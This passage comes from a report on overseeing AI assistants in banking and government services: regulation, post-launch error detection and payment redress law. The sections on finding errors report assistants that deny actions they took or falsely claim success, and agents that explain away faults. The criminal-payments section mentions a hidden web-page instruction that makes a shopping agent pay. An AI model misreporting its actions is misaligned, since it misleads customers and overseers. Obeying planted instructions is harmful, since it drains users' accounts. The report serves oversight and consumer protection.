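Sometimes a change can't wait for tests, for example when a supplier withdraws a model because of a security flaw. For statistical models, the Federal Reserve's guidance allows banks to use a model before validating it in urgent cases, with tighter limits or closer monitoring. A bank could apply the same principle to an assistant by letting it answer general questions but not make payments until testing is finished.

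### What American supervisors expect

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued the revised guidance (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes software that simply applies fixed rules. It therefore doesn't cover an assistant's language model or the code that counts its 14-day deadlines, but it would cover a statistical model that scores its payments for fraud.

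Banks still have to control these systems, and the same footnote leaves them to choose suitable controls through their own risk management and governance. The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers, and its main audience is banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But the agencies can act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, makes the same point about banks' obligations.

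The OCC published more detail in November in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the federal government's new name for AI. The framework's central principle is that controls should depend on the possible consequences of a failure. The OCC observes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

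Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) lists an autonomous payment agent in the highest of the framework's four illustrative tiers and agent-initiated messages to customers in the second-highest. Examiners may treat an action outside the assistant's approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. A bank can detect such actions only if it has written down the approved purpose and kept a log of the assistant's actions.

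Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what a bank may document before release and after a material change. This includes what the system is and isn't for, who can use it, which data it can reach, what it can do, and when staff should review or suspend it. Under the framework, a single validation may not be enough when suppliers change the model or the bank changes its prompts, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

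None of this is compulsory, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. But examiners are asking about the same subjects. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from October, reports that all three agencies had asked banks what limits they place on agents, whether they can audit an agent's decisions, and how they would shut one down. A bank with a good release file could use it to answer these questions.

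### Britain and the European Union

British regulators also rely mainly on general rules. Huyut notes that the Bank of England's principles for managing model risk, SS1/23, cover AI only as part of banks' general use of models. The FCA, which oversees how firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a separate regime makes named senior managers accountable for their areas. A British bank should therefore be able to show who approved its assistant and why that person expected customers to be treated well.

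These rules don't apply to GOV.UK Chat, because the government is not a financial firm. The AI Security Institute helped test the assistant's safety before release, but the institute and the Government Digital Service both belong to DSIT. An assessor from outside DSIT would provide a more independent check of the assistant's accuracy.

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their intended use. An assistant that explains an overdraft or the conditions for a benefit mainly has to meet a transparency duty. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

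Systems that assess a person's creditworthiness are high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. So are systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. High-risk systems need risk management, logs, human oversight and evidence of accuracy. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

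An assistant can drift from one category towards the other, as Govt.nz's did when it tried to determine eligibility itself. A European benefits office whose assistant did this would need to stop the behaviour or ask whether the system had become high-risk. The list of permitted uses is therefore legal evidence as well as an instruction to engineers.

### Are existing rules enough?

Supporters of existing rules argue that the law should address harm regardless of the technology that causes it. A customer who doesn't receive a required notice is in the same position whether a clerk or an assistant left it out. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* describes the OCC's approach as technology-neutral for this reason, with banks handling AI risks within their existing frameworks. Detailed rules would also go out of date quickly, and Stanley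 reports that American regulators consider definitive guidance impractical because the technology is moving so fast.

Critics reply that general rules leave each bank to invent its own standard. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that the April guidance left bankers to work out agentic AI for themselves. Hsu and colleagues called the result a "vacuum" in supervisory expectations. The OCC's framework has since filled some of that gap, but it sets no minimum. In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised regulators in January 2026 for waiting to see what happened, and asked the FCA for guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI.

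People also disagree about whether supervisors can act early enough. Since 2 November 2026, the OCC and the FDIC have been able to issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that a bank fix a problem, only for an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk. Crowell & Moring explain that a possible future violation is not enough by itself. If an assistant seemed likely to mislead customers but would cost the bank little, the agencies might therefore be unable to issue a formal demand until it had actually misled someone. FedScoop reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the agencies to reverse policy changes that restrict examiners' powers, though her stated concern was cyber threats.

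Existing rules can establish that a bank is responsible for what its assistant does, but they don't specify how much testing is enough. One bank could run 50 simulated disputes and another 3,000, and each could find no severe errors and consider its assistant ready. Severe errors could still occur in as many as 6% of disputes after the smaller test, compared with 0.1% after the larger one. A common minimum amount of testing for high-stakes actions would address this problem without restricting which technology a bank may use.

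The EU's law sets minimum duties for some systems, but its categories don't fully match the harm that systems can cause. From December 2027, a benefits office that uses an assistant to assess claims will have to meet the high-risk duties. Those duties won't apply if the assistant only explains the conditions for a benefit, although a wrong explanation can also stop an eligible person from claiming.

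## Finding errors after launch

An error that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 can go undetected in every test before release and then affect people every day. Operators have seven main ways to find such errors, and each misses some of them.

| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flags | Suspicious answers, in every conversation and within seconds | Errors that the checking software also gets wrong |
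| Expert review of samples | Misleading or incomplete answers, and how common they are | Rare errors, and actions that the transcript doesn't show |
| Comparison of transcripts, action logs and account records | Actions that contradict what the assistant told the user | Actions that match the transcript but not what the user meant |
| Repeat contacts | Problems that the assistant failed to solve | People who give up or ask someone else |
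| Complaints | Losses that users notice | Losses that users never discover |
| Appeals | Wrong formal decisions | Wrong information that stopped someone from applying |
| Tests by outsiders | Errors that the operator didn't think to look for | How many users received the same answer |

A bank whose assistant makes payments can use nearly all of these ways to find errors. An assistant that only gives information leaves less evidence of its errors. For example, GOV.UK Chat takes no actions that staff could compare with a record, and DSIT lists no appeals process for it because it makes no decisions.

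### GOV.UK Chat's live monitoring

Software tracks GOV.UK Chat's performance continuously and flags possible safety and quality problems for staff to review, according to GDS. Staff also read conversation logs to find recurring faults. The system keeps each question, its answer and the details of every model response for 12 months. DSIT's privacy notice says that keeping the data this long helps the team find problems its testing missed.

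GDS has published little about what triggers a flag. *Repository*, a page in its developer documentation, lists software for identifying "unintended responses by GOV.UK Chat", but the code is private. *GOV.UK Chat Alerts* covers server errors, slow responses and heavy load. A wrong tax answer that arrived promptly would trigger none of these alerts. The list of alerts dates from October 2024 and is marked as possibly out of date, so the team may have added others.

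Automated checks can also give false reassurance. *Add faithfulness metric* (chaecramb, 2025), a proposed change to GOV.UK Chat's code, describes a score for whether an answer agrees with its sources. A language model compares each claim with the source text and labels it "yes", "no" or "idk" (I don't know), and only a "no" lowers the score. In one trial run, an answer about passports got a perfect score although the model had received no source text and had labelled every claim it judged "idk". A colleague traced the missing text to a bug in a command that developers run by hand. This account comes from an unofficial copy of the discussion, and nothing in it suggests that the bug affected live monitoring. Any operator can test for the same fault by giving its checker an answer with no sources and seeing whether it passes.

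Even a good checker produces many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 15 of 15,000 answers contain a severe error, and a checker catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the other answers. Staff would have to read about 760 flagged answers to find 12 severe errors. Reading 760 answers at random would find fewer than one on average, but the checker would still miss three.

An operator can correct a checker's overall figures by having people mark a sample of the same answers. If the checker flags 12.5% of all answers, and the sample shows that it catches 80% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, the true share of faulty answers is (12.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 10%. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) applies a more elaborate version of this method to a commercial question-answering system with 5.3 million interactions a month. The paper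 calibrates automated scores against a limited number of human judgements to compare a replacement model with the old one.

The longer an operator keeps its records, the more errors it can investigate. Which? reports that GOV.UK Chat users can see their conversations for 90 days, while the government keeps the logs for 12 months. A landlord who got a wrong answer in May 2026 about that month's rent wouldn't have to file the tax return until 31 January 2028, eight months after the log would have been deleted. Ryt Bank discards customers' messages when a session ends, so it may have no transcript at all.

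### How many conversations to read

If an error occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* random conversations all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A reviewer who wants a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once needs to bring that figure down to 5%, so

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

| Share of conversations with the error | Conversations to read | If the transcript hides 26% of the errors |
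|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 598 | 809 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,047 |

The 26% figure comes from Huyut's simulated bank, where assistants sometimes denied an action they had just executed. Reading 809 transcripts makes up for the smaller number of visible errors, but reviewers will still miss errors that don't show up in a transcript. If they also have the action log, they can see both kinds of error and need only 598 conversations.

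These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise 80%, they would need to review 748 conversations instead of 598. Reviewing 2,995 conversations at three minutes each would take one person about 150 hours and would probably find a handful of examples of one error.

The number of conversations checked matters much more than the share. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that experts at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, checked only 0.3% of the case summaries that an AI tool wrote for asylum caseworkers between April and July. If the tool wrote 200,000 summaries, the experts checked 600, enough to reveal an error that affects one in 200. If it wrote 10,000, they checked 30 and had only a 14% chance of seeing such an error. The group also found higher error rates in the live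 samples than in the pilot. Although the tool isn't a public assistant, this result shows that a pilot's accuracy may not last after launch.

### Reading riskier conversations first

Few operators have the staff time to read thousands of conversations to find each rare error. Suppose a bank's assistant has 80,000 conversations a month, 80 of which contain a serious error, and staff have time to read 600. If they choose the 600 at random, they will find no serious errors in more than half of months.

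Now suppose that 4,000 of the conversations are riskier, perhaps because they involve a new payee or a transfer that timed out, and that these contain 60 of the 80 errors. If staff read 400 of the riskier conversations and 200 of the others, they will find about six errors a month.

The raw error rate is misleading because staff read a much larger share of the risky conversations than of the ordinary ones. Six errors in 600 conversations is 1%, ten times the true rate of 0.1%. To estimate the overall rate, the bank has to scale up each group separately. Six errors in 400 risky conversations suggest 60 among all 4,000. In most months staff will find no errors in the 200 ordinary conversations, so the estimate for the whole service will be 60 in 80,000, or 0.075%. About one month in 20, they will find one. Because staff read only one in 380 ordinary conversations, that error counts as 380 in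 the estimate, which jumps to 0.55%.

The estimates are right on average, but the bank can learn little about ordinary conversations from a single month's figure. It should combine several months' figures before deciding whether the overall rate has changed. It also shouldn't drop the ordinary conversations to save time, because staff might find unexpected types of error in them.

### Comparing what the assistant said with what happened

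The bank can check every action, not just a sample, by comparing the transcript, the action log and the customer's account.

| What the assistant told the customer | Action log | Account record | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't cancel this loan" | It cancelled the loan | Loan cancelled | The assistant denied an action it had taken |
| "Your refund is on its way" | No refund | No refund | The assistant claimed an action it hadn't taken |
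| "I've sent 50 to John" | One transfer timed out, and the next succeeded | Two payments of 50 | The first transfer had gone through |
| "I've sent 50 to John Tan" | One transfer of 50 to John Tan | One payment of 50 to John Tan | The customer meant another John |

Ordinary code can compare the log with the account every night and report any difference, which would catch the double payment. Finding the first two errors also requires software that can interpret what the assistant said. None of these comparisons would catch the last error, because all three records match. A benefits office can make similar checks. If the assistant tells a claimant that it has filed a claim but the benefits system has none, staff need to know before the deadline passes.

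*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often assistants claim a success they haven't achieved. It used 9,876 recorded conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which models from eight families served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The assistants failed in 1,730 of these conversations. Software labelled each failed conversation by searching its last message for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to", and a person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

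In 616 of the failures (36%), the assistant claimed to have finished the job. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to infer in its written reasoning that the action must have worked instead of checking. This count includes any failed task that ended with such a claim, so some of these assistants probably did part of the job, or did it wrongly. Huyut counted only claims about actions that never happened, which may be why Huyut found them rare.

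False claims made up nearly half of the failures at the airline and the shop but only 3% at the telephone company, where the simulated customer could check whether the repair had worked. Only one company allowed this kind of check, so other differences could explain the gap. Still, the gap is a good reason for a bank to show the customer the refund from the account record next to the assistant's message.

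Advani then asked five language models to pick out the false successes. He scored each model by how often it rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best model scored 0.64. Giving the models the full task requirements didn't help, because they tended to treat a confident last message as proof of success. A much simpler program that counted words and short phrases scored about 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data.

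When each method could flag a tenth of conversations, the simple program caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. The judge's test set had a much higher proportion of false successes, but adjusting for this raises the judge's share only to about 16%. But half of the program's flags were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.69 when it was trained on conversations from the airline and tested on those from the shop, or the reverse, so each operator would have to train it on examples from its own service. Newer judges may do better than the five tested, which included GPT-4o. Advani recommends using the program only to choose which conversations people should read, and comparing conversations directly with the records where the stakes are high.

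Newer agents still claim success too readily. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of programming agents, the agents reported that their work was complete and named no shortcoming in 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed. In many failures, the agent had already seen evidence of the fault and explained it away.

### Why users' silence is weak evidence

An operator hears about an error only if the user notices and reports it. Suppose a bank's assistant sends 80 customers' payments to the wrong person, and a benefits office's assistant wrongly tells 80 claimants that they don't qualify. In both cases, half of those who notice the error complain. If 90% of the bank's customers notice but only 5% of the claimants do, the bank receives 36 complaints and the benefits office receives two.

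GOV.UK Chat users can send feedback from a menu beside the text box, but only a user who suspects an error will report one, and many who receive a faulty answer would have no way of knowing. If the assistant's published answer rate and accuracy held after release, it gave about 1,300 faulty answers to its first 15,000 questions.

Outside testers can find errors that ordinary users miss. Neidle, the tax specialist who asked about tax-free childcare, also asked whether he would owe tax after selling two MacBooks on eBay for £1,300. According to LBC, the assistant replied that it would depend on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax. Neidle called this "stupid", because that tax doesn't apply to a MacBook. Someone without his knowledge might have tried to work out a gain without realising there was an error to report.

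Repeat contacts are better evidence of unresolved problems than complaints are, but someone who is wrongly told "no" and accepts it has no reason to come back. Privacy protections also make some repeat contacts hard to detect. The government stores GOV.UK Chat's conversations separately from users' login identities, so it can't easily tell whether someone who asked the assistant about a benefit later called a helpline or made a claim. Helpline staff could instead ask callers whether they had used the assistant and what answer they got.

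The operator has to look actively for missed entitlements. It can search the logs for every answer in which the assistant told someone they didn't qualify or were too late, and have benefits specialists read a much larger share of these than of other answers. Testers can also question the live assistant while posing as invented claimants whose entitlement a specialist has already worked out.

### Learning from corrections

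Once staff have found an error, the assistant could in principle learn from it. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on the 97 tasks in τ-Banking without retraining the model. After each conversation, the assistant wrote a rule for handling similar situations, and it could search these rules in later conversations. It attempted every task four times.

| Feedback after each conversation | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
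|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Whether the attempt succeeded | 10.3% | Not tested |
| The same, plus the correct actions after a failure | 17.0% | 39.7% |

The percentages are average success rates over the four attempts. With corrections, Mistral Large went from 9 completed tasks in the first round to 23 in the fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. Claude Sonnet 5's rules also helped Mistral Large, which reached 28.9% with them, well above what it achieved with its own.

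The memory helped when the same task was repeated. In the first round, success was about the same as without a memory, even though by the end of that round the memory held lessons from dozens of other tasks. Even after Mistral Large had passed a task with the help of corrections, it passed on the next attempt only 65% of the time. A bank that corrected an error this way would still have to test whether the correction lasted.

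The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once. They also gave the assistant perfect feedback, which no live service has. If an operator counted every conversation without a complaint as a success, the assistant would learn to repeat wrong answers about benefits. Staff should therefore verify the feedback before the assistant stores a rule based on it, and retest the assistant as they would after any other rule change.

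### From the first signal to a response

Suppose a bank's nightly comparison finds that the assistant cancelled a loan on day 15, one day after the deadline, although the transcript reads as if it had refused. Staff could respond as follows.

| Step | What staff do in this case |
|---|---|
| Preserve the log | Save the transcript, action log and account record, and note which model, prompt, documents and rules were in use |
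| Judge severity | Ask how much the customer could lose, whether the bank can restore the loan, and whether the error is still happening |
| Restrict the function | Stop the assistant from cancelling loans and send these requests to staff, but let it keep explaining the rule |
| Find others affected | List every loan the assistant has cancelled and have ordinary code recount the days |
| Fix | Move the 14-day check from the model into code |
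| Retest | Try signing dates on both sides of the limit, replay the original conversation and repeat the other loan tests |
| Tell users | Tell each affected customer what happened to the loan and what they can do now |

If money is still leaving accounts, staff should restrict the function before they finish judging how severe the error is. They must also save the log early, which takes only minutes, because automatic deletion or a software update could destroy the evidence.

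Staff should start with the action log when they search for other affected customers. Searching the transcripts for cancelled loans would miss this case, because the assistant told the customer that it hadn't cancelled anything. For a wrong answer there may be no action to search for, so staff have to look for questions with a similar meaning. The error may also have begun before the first example anyone noticed, so staff should search back to the change that caused it or, if they can't identify one, to the launch.

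Operators can restrict a single function only if they have built a switch for it. *govuk-chat*, the technical instructions for turning GOV.UK Chat off, describes one switch for the connection that the app uses and another for a web version that departments use for testing. Staff with the right permissions can use either switch, but must record why. When the app's connection is off, the app receives a "service unavailable" error for every question. The instructions describe no switch for a single subject, so if the assistant began giving dangerous answers about one tax, staff might have to choose between leaving it on and withdrawing it from everyone.

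Anyone who notices an error needs to know whom to tell. *Support GOV.UK Chat* explains that a team outside the main GOV.UK programme runs the assistant, so some of the escalation routes differ from those for other GOV.UK applications. A helpline adviser who hears about a wrong answer from a caller needs a simple way to reach that team.

Users who can still limit their loss shouldn't have to wait for the fix to learn about an error. The bank can tell the customer about the cancelled loan on the first day, even if correcting the code takes another month.

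## Correcting wrong payments

Redress means putting the customer back in the position they would have been in without the error. The bank's duty to provide it depends largely on who caused the payment. If a customer agrees to spend $100 and $400 leaves the account, the bank's own assistant may have sent the wrong amount, a shopping agent from another company may have gone over its limit, or a criminal may have made the payment. The customer's statement looks the same in all three cases, but they may get back all of the loss, most of it or nothing.

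### What American law counts as an error

Regulation E governs electronic payments from personal accounts at American banks, including transfers and debit card purchases. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the text with official comments on how to apply it. The CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* lists seven kinds of error, including unauthorised transfers, incorrect transfers and bookkeeping mistakes by the bank.

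The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* treats a transfer as unauthorised only if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by the bank itself and by anyone to whom the customer gave an "access device", which means a card, code or other means of getting into the account.

Regulation E covers many prepaid cards that carry government benefits, but not accounts for needs-tested benefits that state or local agencies administer, such as the food benefit SNAP. If an assistant or a thief spent a family's SNAP balance, any refund would depend on SNAP's own rules.

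### When the bank's own assistant sends the wrong amount

If the customer approves a transfer of $100 and the bank sends $400, that is an incorrect transfer and the bank has to correct it. This is true even though the definition of "unauthorised" excludes the bank's own payments. An official comment frees customers from liability for mistaken transfers by a bank's employees. An assistant isn't an employee, but the bank chose it and runs it, which is a reason to treat its mistakes the same way. The bank should refund the extra $300, any lost interest and any fees it charged because of the error.

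Compensating the customer in full may cost more than that. If the missing $300 makes a rent payment fail, the error procedure covers the bank's overdraft fee but doesn't mention the landlord's late fee. If the bank caused the problem, it should offer to pay both.

The result is less certain when the customer types 100, the assistant drafts a transfer of 400, and the customer approves it without noticing. The bank can argue that it sent what the customer approved, and the customer can reply that the bank's software put the wrong number on the form. Regulation E doesn't settle this dispute, but it affects how the bank must investigate. When the bank has no agreement with the recipient covering that type of transfer, it can't limit its review to the payment instruction if other records about the account could help. A transcript in which the customer asked for 100 is such a record, if the bank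 has kept it.

A bank that finds the mistake itself, perhaps by comparing its logs with customers' accounts each night, can refund the customer without an investigation. But the legal deadlines start only when the customer reports an error, so a customer whose bank tells them about a mistake should still report it in case the refund doesn't arrive.

### When an outside agent exceeds its limit

Suppose the customer gives a shopping agent their debit card details and tells it to spend no more than $100 on a coat, but the agent buys one for $400.

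Under Regulation E, a customer who lends a debit card to a brother for $100 of groceries is "fully liable" if he spends $400, unless the customer had already told the bank that he no longer had permission. The bank received a valid card number and could not have known about the private limit. The customer chose whom to trust and could have withdrawn permission at any time.

It is less clear how the rule applies to software. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and a shopping agent is neither. The rule could be read in two ways, and the customer bears the loss under both. If the company that runs the agent counts as the person who initiated the payment, the customer is liable for what it spent because they gave that company the card details. If the agent counts as the customer's own tool, the customer initiated the payment, so it can't be unauthorised.

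The customer has a better argument if they never handed over their card details. A card company could give the agent its own credential, which only that agent can use and only for up to $100. Regulation E defines an access device as something the customer may use to initiate transfers, and the customer can't use this credential. They could therefore argue that they gave the agent no access device and that it had no authority to spend $400. They would still have to show that they received no benefit, which is difficult if they kept the coat.

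They might also call the payment an incorrect transfer if the bank had received the $100 limit and still let $400 through. A mandate would be useful evidence of that limit. If the customer mentioned the limit only in a chat with the agent, the bank has done nothing wrong.

Goodwin considers it largely settled that someone who gives their credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible to the bank for what follows. But *Agentic AI Payments* (January 2026), from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for American retail banks, lists whether giving an agent access triggers the exception as a core unanswered question. For ordinary card details, the wording of the regulation supports Goodwin's view. The limited credential is a harder case, and a court could reasonably decide it either way.

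The customer may also have a claim against the company behind the agent for breaking its contract or exceeding its authority. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium in autumn 2025 doubted that such claims would help many customers with small losses. Few people would pursue a $300 loss when going to court takes time and money and the terms of most online tools require arbitration and restrict group claims.

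A human agent owes further duties, including loyalty. For example, an estate agent who takes money from someone other than the buyer generally has to tell the buyer and get their consent. If a shopping agent picked the $400 coat because the shop pays the agent's maker a commission, the customer would have a strong complaint under the same duty. But the symposium's participants disagreed about whether the law of agency applies to software.

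Business customers have less protection, because Regulation E covers only personal accounts. Under state law, a bank and a business can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the business even if nobody there authorised it. A shopkeeper whose purchasing agent overspends may therefore have no claim against the bank.

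### When a criminal causes the payment

The customer's rights depend on how the criminal got the money.

| What the criminal does | Position under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| Steals the customer's card and pays with it | Unauthorised |
| Tricks the customer into revealing a code, then pays with it | Unauthorised, because the criminal obtained the access device by fraud |
| Persuades the customer to send the money | Generally not unauthorised, because the customer initiated the transfer |
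| Hides an instruction on a web page that makes the customer's agent pay | Unclear |

In the web page attack, the criminal never obtains the card details. The customer willingly gave them to the agent's company, so the bank might treat the payment like any other overspending by an agent. But the customer could argue that the criminal initiated the payment through the agent. The Consumer Bankers Association asks how the exception applies to a compromised agent but doesn't answer the question. The Bank Policy Institute, another American bank group, argues that agents shouldn't have access to accounts yet because one such attack could empty an account, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

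Section 1005.6 of Regulation E limits a customer's liability for unauthorised payments. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss is liable for at most $50. One who reports it later may be liable for up to $500, but the amount above $50 can include only payments that a prompt report would have prevented.

Suppose a thief steals a card on Monday, and the customer notices that day but doesn't report it until the following Monday. If the thief spent $400 within hours of the theft, the customer loses at most $50, because a report on Wednesday would have come too late to stop the payment. If the thief spent it on Friday, the customer could lose the full $400.

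Customers also have 60 days to report an unauthorised payment that appears on a statement. A customer who misses this deadline can be liable, without any cap, for later payments that a report would have prevented. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on the card, doesn't raise the liability limits. To refuse a claim, the bank has to prove that the payment was authorised.

### Deadlines and provisional credit

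A customer can report an error by telephone within 60 days of the date the bank sends the first statement showing it. The bank may require written confirmation within 10 business days if it gives the customer the notice that assistants often missed in CXBench. It can't wait for that confirmation to start investigating.

The bank normally has 10 business days to decide. It can take longer if it provisionally credits the disputed amount, which the customer can spend in the meantime. This table assumes that the customer reports the error on Monday 1 March 2027 and that the bank closes only at weekends.

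| Latest date | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|
| 15 March | Decide whether there was an error, or give provisional credit |
| 17 March | Tell the customer the amount and date of any credit it gave on 15 March |
| 15 April | Finish an ordinary investigation (45 days) |
| 30 May | Finish an investigation of a debit card purchase, a payment from abroad or a payment on a new account (90 days) |

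The 90-day limit covers all debit card purchases from merchants, including orders by post and telephone, so it probably covers an agent's online purchases too. A customer could therefore depend on the provisional credit for nearly three months. The bank may hold back up to $50 of it if it has good reason to believe the payment was unauthorised. But if the bank concludes within 10 business days that the agent's payment was authorised, it doesn't have to give any credit.

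Once the bank has decided, it has one business day to correct an error and three to report the result. If it finds no error, it has to explain why in writing and, if the customer asks, provide the documents it relied on. It can take back the provisional credit, but for five business days it must honour the customer's cheques and regular payments that the credit would have covered, without an overdraft charge. The bank can't charge for the investigation if there was an error. If there wasn't, an official comment doesn't ban a charge but warns that it could discourage customers from reporting errors in good faith.

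The documents could show a customer whether the bank's assistant misread a request. They are less useful when an outside agent is involved. If that agent's company holds the records and has no agreement with the bank, the bank can simply tell the customer so, and the customer has to ask the company for the records.

An assistant that answers customers' questions can make the bank miss these deadlines. "Has my rent gone out?" is a routine enquiry, but "What is this $400 payment?" can count as notice of an error because it asks the bank to explain a transfer. An assistant that replies with the merchant's name and closes the conversation may have ignored a legal claim. The bank can require customers to report errors to a particular telephone number or address, but only if it has reasonable procedures for directing them there. The bank should therefore test whether its assistant recognises such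 questions and passes them on the same day. Staff make mistakes here too. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*, from the Federal Reserve, reports that examiners continue to find violations of these procedures.

### How credit cards differ

Regulation Z limits a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct makes it reasonable for others to believe that someone has permission. An agent with permission to spend $100 may look the same to a shop as one with permission to spend $400. Goodwin thinks apparent authority arguably covers an agent that exceeds its limit, while the Consumer Bankers Association calls the position unclear at best.

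The main advantage of a credit card is that a customer can dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. Someone who refuses the $400 coat when it arrives therefore has an argument under Regulation Z that Regulation E doesn't offer, though the shop can respond that it delivered what the agent ordered. The customer can also withhold the disputed amount from their card payment during the dispute, whereas with a debit card the money has already left the account.

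The table shows the likely results for a customer who agreed to spend $100.

| Who caused the $400 payment | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own assistant, after the customer approved $100 | The bank returns $300 | The bank takes $300 off the bill |
| A shopping agent using card details from the customer | The customer probably pays, unless the shop accepts a return | The customer may be able to dispute a coat they refused, usually at the shop's expense |
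| A thief with a stolen card | The customer loses no more than $50 if they report it promptly | The customer loses no more than $50 |

### European and British rules

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires faster refunds. A bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment, unless it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities. Customers must notify the bank without undue delay, and within 13 months at most. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU.

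If someone uses a lost or stolen card, the customer can lose up to €50 in the EU or £35 in Britain. Customers who were grossly negligent can be liable for the whole loss, whereas carelessness does not affect liability under American law. A European bank might consider giving an AI agent the password for an account grossly negligent.

European and British banks also have to use strong customer authentication, which means at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For most online payments, the customer's approval must be tied to a particular amount and payee, so an approval for €100 doesn't work for €400. If the bank didn't require this authentication, the customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. Some payments are exempt, including some that a merchant takes under an earlier agreement. If an agent buys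 something while its user is asleep, the payment has to qualify for an exemption or use an approval given in advance.

PSD2 has no direct equivalent of the American rule about people the customer gave access to, but it regulates companies that start bank transfers on a customer's behalf. If one of them makes an unauthorised payment, the customer's bank refunds the customer first. If the company was at fault, it then compensates the bank. The customer doesn't have to work out which company's software failed. This arrangement doesn't cover an agent that just types in card details.

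A card customer may also be entitled to a refund under PSD2 if they agreed to a payment without knowing the exact amount and the merchant then took more than they could reasonably have expected. They have eight weeks to ask for it. A recorded limit of €100 would be good evidence that they didn't expect to pay €400, though the rule wasn't written for shopping agents.

Britain and the United States differ most in how they treat customers whom criminals trick into sending money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of this fraud for domestic bank transfers of up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. They may deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. A British customer who lost £400 this way would normally get at least £300 back, while an American who lost $400 would usually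 have no claim under Regulation E.

The EU is moving partly in the same direction. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and member states provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which would require banks to refund customers tricked by fraudsters posing as their bank. The regulation has a long transition period, so national laws based on PSD2 still govern payments made in 2026.

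### Who should pay when an agent overspends

American banks don't all want the same response. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks immediate changes to the law are unlikely and may be unnecessary. It suggests private rules that would bind developers, merchants, marketplaces and banks, as card networks' rules already bind their members. Such rules could benefit banks, which expect customers to come to them first, by passing some of the cost to developers. The Bank Policy Institute has asked for more public scrutiny. Its representative told Congress in June that lawmakers and regulators should consider what happens when an agent makes a payment without authority, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). FedScoop reports that some institutions already hold customers liable if they give agents access to their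 accounts.

Six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, published joint principles in September. The banks called the allocation of liability "unclear and inefficient" and said that disputes leave out some of the companies involved, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). If the company that supplied the agent takes no part in a dispute, the bank and the shop may argue over a mistake that neither made or can explain.

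One reason to protect consumers is that they can't inspect an agent's software or negotiate its terms, and their losses are often too small to sue over. The National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group that took part in the symposium, has long argued that the law behind Regulation E should also protect people whom criminals trick into paying. History also supports stronger protection. Even the Consumer Bankers Association credits the limits on liability that Congress set in 1978 with giving people the confidence to switch from cash and cheques to electronic payments. Most consumers seem to lack that confidence in agents. In research by PYMNTS, only 24% were willing to let one both shop and pay.

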